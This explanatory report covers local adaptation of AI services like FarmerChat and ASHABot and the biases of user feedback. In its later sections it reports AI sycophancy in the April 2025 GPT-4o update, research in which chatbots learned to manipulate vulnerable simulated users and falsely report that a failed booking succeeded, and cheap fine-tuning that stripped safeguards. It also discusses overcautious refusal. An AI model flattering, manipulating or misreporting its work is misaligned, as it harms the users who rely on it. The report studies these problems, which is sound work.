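Most teams began with in-context changes because these required few resources. VetBot's developers added dialect words to the model's instructions until there were too many. They then asked farmers to use standard Tamil, and the farmers adapted.

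In-weight adaptation took far more labour. ReadAI's makers collected about 2,500 hours of speech from 180,000 children, and 2,900 volunteers spent 475 hours labelling some of it. The makers had to redo recordings made with noise-cancelling microphones, because children take the test in noisy places. In-context services also need people. Teachers had to review about 4,800 Shiksha Copilot lesson plans in every state (800 for each of six grades), and they must repeat this whenever the curriculum changes. One of the project's experts thought this workload threatened the project's future.

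Dennison and colleagues conclude that human resources mattered more than technical expertise. The interviews make this plausible but can't establish it. The researchers picked only services that had active users, were free to use and were run by non-profits. Abandoned projects may have had just as many experts. The researchers also interviewed no farmers, mothers or patients, and two of the four researchers had helped to develop three of the services. VetBot came closest to failure in the sample. It relied on volunteers without institutional backing and struggled to spread.

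The teams checked for accuracy and obvious dangers. They lacked the time and money to look for subtler harms such as caste bias, so local adaptation did not protect users from them.

### FarmerChat's surveys

The Rockefeller Foundation, which supports FarmerChat, reports more than a million installs and ten million questions. In 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), interviewers phoned 450 randomly chosen Kenyan users, and 96% said their farming had improved. Such self-reports can be misleading, since stove owners in Orissa also praised a stove that did little for them.

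The survey also had a better test, in which interviewers knew what each farmer had last asked the app but not what it had answered. About two-thirds of the farmers said they had acted on the answer. When analysts compared the reported actions with the advice, 49% matched at least partly. So perhaps a third of the farmers did something that resembled the advice, and some of them might have done it without the app.

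The users were also an unusual group. Just over half had university, polytechnic or higher education, and only 28% were women. Some complained that they couldn't use the app without mobile data. In a separate survey of more than 800 farmers who used the five services that Collis and colleagues describe, half of those who hadn't followed the advice said they couldn't get or afford what they needed.

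A randomised trial running until March 2027 should give a better answer. The plan registered in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) covers 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya. Half will get FarmerChat, and the researchers will compare farmers' knowledge, practices and income between the two groups. *AgroAskAI* (2025), which presents a rival system, reports that FarmerChat couldn't be evaluated independently because it required users to upload their own material or join a registered team.

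### ASHABot and the busy supervisors

ASHABot answers questions from India's ASHAs, community health workers who start with three to four weeks of training. The Indian charity Khushi Baby and Microsoft Research built it by in-context adaptation, with GPT-4 writing answers from government handbooks and guidelines. If these didn't contain an answer, the system sent the question to several of the nurse-midwives who supervise ASHAs, and replied once at least three agreed.

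*ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the chatbot on 374 questions before its launch. The chatbot gave 273 accurate and complete answers and nine wrong ones, and 75 times it said it didn't know. Three of the wrong answers came from inconsistencies, such as conflicting doses, in government-approved documents. Two doctors checked other samples and scored the answers' accuracy at 94% and 85%.

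In the field study, 20 ASHAs and 15 supervisors in Rajasthan had access to the service for 107 days. The ASHAs sent 1,761 messages, 555 of them from one worker. About 59% of the messages were follow-up questions that ASHABot suggested and workers only had to tap, so the logs are a poor record of what ASHAs wanted to know.

The human backup mostly failed. ASHABot couldn't answer 264 clinical questions, and the supervisors agreed on an answer to only 19 of them. Those answers took an average of 59 hours, and by then the ASHAs had usually looked elsewhere. The supervisors were busy and got nothing for the extra work. Some thought the questions were silly, and some feared that admitting ignorance would count against them. CataractBot used a similar backup with more success, and Dennison and colleagues point out that its doctors were already answering patients on WhatsApp.

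Many ASHAs liked being able to ask things they were embarrassed to ask a supervisor, but others held back. One typed a question about menstruation and deleted it because she thought the male field worker who had introduced the service was replying. Another avoided asking about domestic violence in case someone traced the question to her.

By mid-2025 about 5,000 health workers were using ASHABot. The published evaluation covers accuracy, use and opinions, but doesn't show whether patients were better off. The interviewers spoke only to the more active participants.

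### Do local models do better on local tasks?

With open weights, groups that could never afford to train a model from scratch can adapt an existing one. At Sunbird AI in Uganda, Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) adapted Qwen 3, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. In *Sunflower*, they report the best comprehension so far in most Ugandan languages, and argue that a regional group can cover a country's many languages more efficiently than a global developer, which begins with the most widely spoken. In *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models*, Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues (2026) adapted models to Wolof, which 23 million people speak, mostly in Senegal. The larger versions were competitive with much bigger commercial systems. These researchers work for the French telecoms company Orange, so a model adapted to a local language may still belong to a foreign company.

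Some adapted models' leads over commercial models are smaller than they look. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) reports that an adapted model with 14 billion parameters scored 79.2% on Swahili maths, against 68.0% for GPT-4o. But the marking program rejected some GPT-4o answers because of extra characters around the number, and other researchers had measured GPT-4o at 78.8% with a better prompt. The adapted model therefore roughly matched a commercial model from 2024. Earlier training on African languages, of the kind *AfriqueLLM* (2026) describes, may explain most of this result, since models that began with it scored at least 13 points higher.

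On broader tests, the leading general models score highest. In *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), which covers regional knowledge in many languages, four of them beat every open-weight model, and the best open-weight model was 12.4 points behind the leader. Yet all the models scored lower on knowledge found mainly in local sources than on well-documented regional facts, by about 14 points on average. This problem also affects rich countries, as *CARTE* (2026) found that open-weight models lose accuracy on regional matters within France, including local farming.

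Models that a country develops for itself don't necessarily know it better than general-purpose models do. In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o matched or beat such models on cultural questions. It scored 5 out of 5 on the Norwegian questions. A Nordic model scored 1.8, though it was probably far smaller. Governments may still want their own models in order to have more control. Rawat and colleagues describe "sovereign AI" as the ability of states, firms and communities to avoid depending on a few dominant suppliers.

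The language of the question also matters. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) tested about 80 models and separated their general skill in English from what they knew about a place. Nearly all could draw on more local knowledge when asked in the local language. The leading models in *INCLUDE-2.0* also tended to do better in the original language than in English translation, while most open-weight models did worse in the original. Going through English may therefore help the Embu service if its model is weak and hurt it if the model is strong. Its staff could check by running the same hundred questions with and without the English step.

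A local model can quickly lose its lead. The PROMPTS team trained its own Swahili model, and commercial models later overtook it. A developer on the project defended the decision, saying that waiting a year for better models would have left hundreds of thousands of mothers without answers. That seems reasonable. The team also labelled about 100,000 real messages by hand to train a program that spots emergencies, and messages like these remain useful for testing later models.

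Running a model can also cost more than the estimated price per answer. Singh and colleagues estimate that an answer from a small self-hosted model costs less than 1% of what one from GPT-4 did. But a service with few callers would pay for many idle hours if it kept a processor running day and night, which would cost about $17,500 a year at the $2 an hour they assume.

### What can go wrong with local control

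Further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 chat model on ordinary, harmless instructions, and the share of their harmful test requests it complied with rose from under 1% to about 16%. They also removed most of the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. Current models may resist better, but a charity that tunes a model on farming advice should repeat the safety tests afterwards, in the languages its users speak. The PROMPTS team added safety examples to its training data to guard against this weakening.

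Local authorities can also adapt a system against the interests of some of its users. The government of Andhra Pradesh, in India, promotes natural farming and opposes chemicals, so FarmerChat uses only the state's documents there. The policy may well be good for soil and health, but a farmer losing his crop to a pest may never learn that FarmerChat would suggest a pesticide to a farmer in another state. Ramjee and colleagues also warn that a government might use ASHABot's records to monitor health workers and decide their pay, which would give them good reason to stop asking sensitive questions.

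People may not notice such changes, because official backing makes them trust a service more. PROMPTS carries the county government's name, and some ASHAs believed ASHABot because they thought whatever the government says is correct.

Responsibility is hard to assign when several organisations have shaped an answer. If ASHABot gives a wrong dose, the fault could lie in the government's handbook, in Khushi Baby's choice of documents or in how the model used them. European rules assign responsibility mostly by scale. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, an organisation that further trains a general-purpose model normally counts as the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Tuning on 12,000 examples uses far less than that, although the deployer can still have duties for the service it offers.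 A farmer in Embu would need Kenyan law or a contract to give her someone to complain to.

A workable division would make each party responsible for what only it can control. The developer would be responsible for the model's ability in the languages it advertises, for the built-in safeguards, and for announcing changes in advance. The deployer would be responsible for its documents, instructions and tests, and for providing enough staff for any human help it promises. A deployer that tunes the weights would also become responsible for any safeguards the tuning damaged. Small deployers will struggle even with this list, so funders might do better to pay for shared document collections than for another model in a language that commercial models already handle well.

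### Fixed limits with local freedom inside them

In 2023, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues proposed a three-tier scheme in which governments would set limits that nobody could lift, companies would add their own rules, and users would adapt the model within those limits and rules. Some developers already do something similar. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets a few absolute prohibitions and lets deployers restrict or adjust much of the rest. A deployer may stop Claude from discussing a subject, but Claude should still tell users that it can't help with that subject, so they can ask elsewhere. A similar rule would suit Andhra Pradesh, where FarmerChat could follow the state's policy and also tell farmers that it covers only natural methods.

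One objection is that a single list of limits can't be right everywhere. ASHABot refuses questions about the sex of an unborn baby because Indian law forbids revealing it, but parents in many other countries routinely ask. A worldwide list would have to leave this limit out or impose it on everyone. Some limits therefore have to be national, which returns power to the authorities who might misuse it. An international tier could at least protect a few things from both companies and governments, such as the user's right to know that a subject is off limits.

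Limits are also hard to enforce. The developer can't see what happens to a downloaded model, and anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing requests. Even in a rented model, safeguards may fail outside English, as GPT-4's did. This is a reason to enforce the most important limits outside the model as well. For example, a simple program could compare every dose in an answer with an approved maximum for the child's weight.

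The approved maximum dose might be wrong. When ASHABot's testers found mistakes in the government's documents, they added corrections that doctors had checked and told the system to prefer them. If a ministry or a company abroad had controlled those doses as fixed limits, the charity could only have reported the mistake and waited. Whoever sets a limit would need to name someone who can correct it within days.

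## What can user feedback correct, and what can it distort?

No one can correct a wrong dose limit until they learn it is wrong. Users often find such faults first, and they know things about their own circumstances that no developer could look up. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compares answers that models revised with and without users' feedback. The revisions that used feedback fixed the problem significantly more often. AI models that judged the revisions often missed the improvement and preferred a worse answer written without feedback. A developer that uses AI graders in place of users will therefore overlook some improvements.

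The form of the feedback also affects what developers can correct. If the nurse types that her clinic doesn't stock the recommended drug, anyone who reads her message can see what to change, whereas if she only presses thumbs-down, the developer learns just that somebody was unhappy.

### Six routes, and the people they miss

| Route | What reaches the developer | Whom it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
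| Ratings | Thumbs-up, thumbs-down or a heart on an answer | The great majority, who never rate anything, and people whose messaging service has no button |
| Complaints | Emails, forum posts, public criticism | People who don't write the company's language or don't expect a reply |
| Usage analysis | Summaries of what many users discuss | People who have stopped using the system, and very small groups |
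| Incident reports | Accounts of actual harm | People who never connect the harm with the AI system, or have nobody to report it to |
| Paid raters | Choices between answers | Anyone the labelling company doesn't recruit |
| Public consultation | Opinions on how a model should behave | People whom nobody invites, or who can't spare the time |

Usage analysis comes closest to capturing the experience of users who don't give feedback, much as the transmitters in Kenyan pump handles could reveal a breakdown that no villager had reported. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude using Clio, a tool in which AI models label and summarise conversations and group similar ones, so that researchers can study the groups without reading the conversations. The data came from Anthropic's own consumer service, so a nurse who used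 Claude through a charity's app would have been left out. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation and usually couldn't tell whether the user had followed Claude's advice. Clio protects privacy partly by leaving out groups below a minimum size, so the few dozen nurses in one district could be missing from the results.

Developers can also track what people do with an answer, such as whether they copy it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that people often copy a useful answer to a factual question but seldom copy anything from a casual chat, however much they enjoy it. A missing signal therefore doesn't mean that a user disliked the answer, and even with a factual question, the nurse might write the dose on her hand instead of copying the text.

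Incident reports contain the most serious cases but probably the fewest. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, draws largely on news stories, so it tends to miss harms that journalists haven't heard about. If a child in a remote clinic gets worse after a wrong dose, the family may blame the illness and not report it.

### Why badly served users often leave quietly

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that dissatisfied customers can either stop buying, which he called exit, or complain and try to get the product improved, which he called voice. Complaining takes effort and may achieve nothing, so people tend to do it when leaving is difficult, when they feel loyal, or when they think somebody will listen.

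Hirschman's idea grew out of a puzzle about the Nigerian railways, which served their customers badly. Competition from lorries over long distances should have forced the railways to improve, but public money covered their losses, so losing customers did little to alarm the managers. The customers with the most reason to complain had also switched to lorries.

A free chatbot is in a similar position. The nurse can go back to her paper handbook in a moment, and the developer loses no income when she does. She has little reason to believe that a company abroad would act on a complaint in her language. American air passengers behave as Hirschman's theory suggests. They tweet more when flights run late, especially where one airline dominates the city and switching is hard, and airlines are more likely to answer their more valuable customers. The users who got GPT-4o restored in August 2025 were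 also well placed to use voice, since they were attached to one model and many paid for it.

Unhappy users don't always stay silent, though. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a commercial AI system whose ratings suggested that 34% of its answers were satisfactory, when a corrected estimate put the share at 83%, because unhappy users had rated far more often than satisfied ones. This is compatible with Hirschman's argument, because an annoyed user may be more likely to rate than a satisfied one in the same office, while users in a distant clinic all rate less than those in the office. The first tendency makes a system look worse than it is, and the second underrepresents the people it serves worst.

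### When approval rises and users are worse off

Suppose 5% of an assistant's users work in rural clinics, a context the developers don't observe, and rate answers a fifth as often as everyone else. Clinic users then supply one rating for every 95 from the majority, or about 1% of the total. Now suppose an update raises approval by 2 points among the majority and lowers it by 40 points among clinic users.

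true change = 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 40 = −0.1 points

measured change = (95 ÷ 96) × 2 − (1 ÷ 96) × 40 ≈ +1.6 points

The developer sees a clear improvement and releases the update. It would have done so even if approval among the clinics had fallen from 100% to zero, because the measured average would still have risen by 0.9 points.

Counting everyone equally would help less than one might hope, because a fall of 0.1 points in the average looks like a tie. Averaging also puts a slightly friendlier tone for an office worker on the same scale as a wrong dose for a child. If the clinic staff give up on the assistant, even a perfect survey of the remaining users will show that all of them are happier than before.

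With 10,000 ratings of each version, about 100 would come from clinics, which is plenty to reveal a drop of 40 points if the developer knew which users worked in clinics. But by definition, the developer has no data on an unobserved context.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known failure of user feedback, an update that OpenAI released in April 2025 made GPT-4o sycophantic for everyone at once. The model flattered users or agreed with them at the expense of accuracy or good sense. OpenAI gives its account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

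During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on whether they are correct, safe and liked by users, among other things, and adjusts the model to earn higher scores. This update added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also used fresher training data and changed the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

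OpenAI's standard tests of the new version gave mostly good results. So did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of other users. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so the testers had no figures to support their concerns. The company released the version because users liked it, and later called that the wrong decision.

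The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. On Sunday night OpenAI changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates and their known faults. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would now weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It admitted that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users, and said it was exploring "democratic feedback" on how ChatGPT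 should behave.

User feedback probably helped cause this failure, and then helped end it. Many small signs of approval had favoured the flattering model, but people made the problem hard to ignore by posting its worst answers publicly. Their complaints worked within days because the fault was easy to recognise and hundreds of millions of people could see it. A fault that appeared only in Hausa, or only in questions about goats, would not have drawn so many complaints so quickly.

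OpenAI's account leaves the cause uncertain. The company called it an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

### What a model learns from hearts

Meta's paper *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training the company's chatbot with the hearts that people can put on its messages. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which answers would get a heart, then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction carried. They tested each version on at least a million messages from real users.

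| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts given | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +10% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score came from another model, trained on the judgments of paid raters. The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from 1,000 hearts per million messages to about 1,280. The chatbot gained the extra hearts by becoming more cheerful and saying goodbye too early, because people often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant chat. In some conversations it said goodbye at every turn.

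Some of the side effects would hurt users in unfamiliar circumstances more than other users. Responses from both heart-trained versions included about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline's, and without those questions a user may never mention that the nearest hospital is a day away. The model that predicted hearts also scored proper refusals too low and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues still recommend using hearts at a low weight, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. That seems reasonable for choosing a chatbot's tone, but hearts are a poor guide to whether its advice is right.

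### Why training can strengthen agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when training on people's preferences makes a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees with it with probability p. When training pushes the model only gently,

change in p ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × (average score for agreeing − average score for correcting),

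where β measures how hard training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers. Take a model that agrees 20% of the time, and let β times the gap in scores be 0.5. Agreement rises by 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 8 points, to 28%. If the model knew the subject well and agreed only 1% of the time, the same training would add just half a point. If corrections scored higher than agreement, the gap would be negative and training would make the model more honest.

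The researchers took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user to each. For each question, they used publicly available scoring models to rate 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger batch produced more sycophancy on those questions and less on the others. So training on preferences often helps correct users' mistakes, but in a large minority of cases it reinforces them.

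The factor p × (1 − p) is a reason to worry about users far from the developers, because a model is likely to be less sure about storing millet in Niger than about the capital of France, and so easier to sway. This is an inference from the formula, since the experiments covered only ordinary factual questions. A thumbs-up also almost always comes from the person who asked the question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy gets worse when that person rates the answer, because they are more likely to share the mistake.

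One proposed fix for sycophancy subtracts a penalty from a model's training score whenever the model agrees with a false belief. The paper proposing it proves that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible, but it doesn't train a model this way. The penalty also requires a program that can reliably tell when a user is wrong and the model is going along with it. No such program exists for local facts that the developer doesn't know.

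### Harm aimed at a few users

Training on user feedback may teach a chatbot to give harmful advice only to the users who reward it. In an early simulation, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained small models on ratings from simulated users, played by other AI models. In one scenario, users asked a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs. Most gave high ratings to sensible advice, but some, whom the experimenters had described as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings when it encouraged the urges. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving the rest sensible advice.

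In another scenario, users asked for a travel booking and couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. The chatbot learned to tell them the booking had gone through. When the researchers used an AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but began to talk users out of their trips. Mixing in ordinary safety training data improved the model's results on safety tests but barely reduced the harm in the therapy scenario, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language detected no change in the model that harmed only the 2%.

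The study used models from 2024, and the experimenters invented the users and decided what they would reward. It shows what models can learn when a few people reward harmful answers, but not how many real people reward them.

Later work with real users partly supports this. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. They flagged those in which Claude might have distorted someone's beliefs, made a moral judgment on the person's behalf, or taken over a personal decision. All three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval was well below average when people had noticed the harm because they regretted sending a message that Claude wrote. It was above average when they had apparently come to believe something false, such as a conspiracy theory, without noticing the harm.

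Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The ratings applied to whole conversations, and the researchers couldn't know how the same people would have rated a better answer. They also tested a scoring model of the kind Anthropic uses in training, and selecting answers with it neither increased nor reduced such behaviour by much. So Anthropic's training did not simply reproduce its users' ratings. Neither this study nor the Meta experiment found a deployed model that had learned to single out vulnerable people, though such a model would be hard to spot if it behaved well with everyone else.

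### Recruiting raters in more countries

A developer can try to reach the missing users by paying them for feedback. In 2024 Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 models and rated the models' answers. It covered far more countries than earlier datasets, but only 1% of its comparisons were in a language other than English.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that user feedback is also limited by the answers people can choose from. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and found that preferences varied widely within every country. For example, some people who mention a loss want religious comfort and others want secular advice. The 21 models they tested nearly always gave secular, individualistic answers in English,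 which suited only about 41% of the people surveyed. If all four answers on a rater's screen are secular, she can't show that she wanted a prayer. Similarly, if all four answers tell a nurse to refer her patient to a hospital, she can't show that there is no hospital to send the patient to.

The researchers checked whether this mattered by training models on PRISM's questions, with an AI judge standing in for raters who held a particular set of values. With PRISM's original answers, none of the four training methods they tried taught a model those values. They then had a single model write four answers reflecting diverse values and trained on those instead. The tuned models beat the original models in roughly 70 to 90% of comparisons, up from little better than chance. Because the same AI judge picked the preferred answers and graded the results, this shows that models can learn from a better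 choice of answers, but not that people in Brazil or India liked the outcome.

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English, from 3,603 people. It has much more data per person than PRISM but covers only five countries, none of them in Africa. The raters came through a data-labelling platform, so even in those countries the dataset leaves out people without the time or equipment for such work.

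### Letting the public write the rules

Developers can consult the public about general rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them, then trained a model to follow the resulting rules. This model showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's own rules, and did about as well in language and maths. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people from various countries to compare answers, and changed parts of its published rules where participants disagreed with them.

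These exercises show that the public can influence a model without making it less capable. They suit questions of value better than questions of fact, for example whether a chatbot should take sides in a family quarrel. An organiser who doesn't know that clinics run out of a drug won't ask about it, just as the machine designers never asked about yellow circuit boards. A thousand people chosen to represent a country will also include very few rural nurses.

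### Counting the quiet users for more

In the clinic example, a developer could recover the true change of −0.1 points by counting each clinic rating five times. The developer would need to know which ratings came from clinics and how rarely clinic staff submit them. They would also have to assume that the few staff who submit ratings are typical of those who don't.

Morandi and Viswanathan tested a more elaborate correction on a public collection of AI answers. They treated GPT-4's scores as the truth and simulated users who rated selectively. The plain average of the ratings was wrong by 25 to 43 points. When they supplied rough outside knowledge of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users rate, their method was wrong by 4 to 13 points. Without that knowledge, similar methods were still wrong by 22 to 33 points.

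Unless we know how likely satisfied and unhappy users are to rate, we can't use statistics to work out how many were satisfied, because very different situations can produce the same ratings. Suppose 1,000 conversations yield ten thumbs-up and ten thumbs-down. That could mean half the users were satisfied and 2% of each group rated, or that 80% were satisfied and unhappy users were four times as likely to rate.

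The method also groups conversations by topic, not by type of user. A nurse's question about a feverish child would go in the same group as a London parent's, and the parents would outvote her there too. A charity that runs its own service for nurses could do better, since it already knows who its users are.

### Measuring results instead of approval

Approval can mislead even when every user gives feedback, as it did when health workers in Kano praised advice that hardly reduced their errors. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) instead measured whether talking to a model changed what people believed and what they then did, including decisions with real stakes. Its experiments covered public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. Such a test can detect a model that misleads people even when they are happy with it.

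Developers can more easily measure whether users come back. Meta's researchers found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. They also warn that such long-term signals are hard to predict from particular answers. Users can also return without benefiting. Sharma and colleagues describe people who consulted Claude before almost every small decision. They would score very highly on a measure of return visits.

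Somebody therefore has to choose which result to measure, and the choice matters. BRAC paid its teachers according to what mothers remembered, and the mothers learned the recipe but at first seldom used it. For the nurse's service, the charity could phone a random sample of nurses a week after they asked a question, and ask what they gave the child and how the child was. If an update cut the share of good outcomes by 40 percentage points, 50 calls for each version would be enough to detect it. Detecting a drop of five points would take about 1,600 calls for each version, more than most small charities could manage.

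## Can an AI system find out what its user's situation is?

When a charity phones the nurse to ask how the child is, she has already given the medicine. The system might have given better advice if it had first asked her whether the child could get to a hospital. An AI system can ask such a question, unlike a pump or a stove, but it has no reason to if it wrongly assumes the child can get to one.

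### When is a question worth asking?

Questions take time, and a nurse with a queue of patients will soon give up on a system that asks ten of them. A simple rule is to ask when

chance that the assumption is wrong × cost of being wrong > cost of the question.

Suppose that wrongly assuming a hospital is nearby does 100 units of harm, and that making the nurse answer a question does 5. If the model assigns a 90% probability to a nearby hospital, the expected harm of going ahead is 10, so it should ask. If it assigns 98%, the expected harm is only 2, so it won't ask. But if only 60% of the users in this unobserved context have a hospital within reach, the true expected harm is 40, and the model fails to ask because its probability is wrong, even though its decision rule is sound.

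The model's confidence could even be correct on average. Suppose that 5% of users work in such clinics and that everyone else has a hospital nearby. The assumption then holds for 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.6, or 98%, of all users. A developer who wanted to minimise the average loss would leave the question out, because asking everyone would add a loss of 5 per user and prevent an average loss of only 2. The clinics would bear the whole loss from not asking. Asking only the clinics would add a loss of 5 per user there and prevent a loss of 40, but the system would have to recognise that it was talking to a clinic, and more generally when a user's situation is unfamiliar.

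*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) gives the rule in a more general form. A question is worth the expected value of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected value of the best action now, and the system should ask if this exceeds the loss from asking. A question whose answer wouldn't change the advice is worth nothing, however unsure the system is. A fixed confidence threshold works badly because the right threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be. If asking loses 5 points, the system should ask below 95% confidence when a mistake loses 100 points, but only below 50% when a mistake loses 10.

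In tests with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the models estimated the probabilities themselves, so the method does not protect against confident errors.

### Assistance games

The rule for asking comes from decision theory of the early 1960s. Two later ideas about robots deal with what a machine should do when it doesn't know what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game, now usually called an assistance game, in which a machine tries to help a person without knowing at first what the person wants. It consists of:

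- a set of possible states of the world, and the probability of moving from one to another, given what the person and the machine do
- a set of actions for the person and another for the machine
- a parameter θ, which describes what the person wants and which only the person can see
- a reward that depends on the state, both players' actions and θ, and that both players receive
- starting probabilities for the states and for θ, which both players know
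- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

The person and the machine share one reward, so both gain when the person teaches the machine what they want and the machine learns it. The machine revises its probabilities for θ, which represents what the person wants, after everything the person does.

In the paper's example, a person wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1. She makes two items while the machine watches. The machine then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each. It starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely, and it expects her to make two staples if θ is below a third, two paperclips if θ is above two thirds, and one of each otherwise. The table shows what each of the machine's choices would be worth to her, based on its revised estimate of θ.

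| The person makes | Machine's average estimate of θ | 90 staples | 50 of each | 90 paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1/6 | 75 | 50 | 15 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| Two paperclips | 5/6 | 15 | 50 | 75 |

So the machine copies a clear preference and makes some of each if the person seems undecided.

The person can also do better by acting as a teacher. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she likes staples slightly more. Two staples would be worth 1.02 to her, and one of each only 1.00. But if she makes two staples, the machine may make 90 more, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, it makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. She gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. A machine that treated her behaviour as a plain record of her tastes would miss her attempt to teach it.

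Such a game can easily include asking questions as another action the machine can take to learn about θ. The parameter can also represent a fact about the user's circumstances, such as whether she can reach a hospital.

### Inverse reward design

In the second idea, the machine starts with a goal that somebody wrote down. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that a written goal is evidence of what its author wanted only in the settings the author had in mind. They assume that designers tend to write goals that work well where they test them:

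P(written goal | true goal, test setting) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the written goal produces in the test setting),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β measures how good the designer is at writing goals. The machine combines this with its starting probabilities, using Bayes' rule, to work out which true goals could lie behind the written one.

For example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She gives dirt and grass a score each and tests the robot on maps made up of the two, but doesn't think of lava. Any score for lava would have produced the same behaviour on her maps, so the scores she wrote don't show whether she would mind the robot driving through it. Suppose the robot considers three possible scores for a square of lava and loses one point for each step. It can reach the target in four steps, one of them across lava, or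 in eight steps around it.

| Possible score for lava | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −3 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| Average | −7 | −8 |

The paper's robot judges each route by its worst case, so it goes around the lava. A robot that went by the average would still cross it. In simulations, the paper's robot entered lava less often than one that took the written goal literally. Both robots did worse when a program first classified every square as one of the known types, because the program sometimes labelled lava as a target. A chatbot that treats all questions about feverish children alike has a similar weakness.

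The idea applies to the rule that medical answers should end in a referral. If its author was thinking of places with doctors, the rule is poor evidence of what the author would want in places without them.

### The main objections

Caution can be as bad as carelessness. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid good things, such as a giant pot of gold. A chatbot that became cautious in unfamiliar clinics might refuse to discuss doses or keep recommending a hospital, which would make it least useful to the people with nobody else to ask. The researchers expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would help more than caution alone.

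A machine can also consider only the possibilities available to it. No formula would have made the factory engineers think of yellow circuit boards, for example. Inverse reward design needs a list of possible goals that includes something close to the true one. It also needs a list of the settings in which the designer tested the written goal. A robot's designer can supply her test maps, but nobody can list the settings behind a language model's training text.

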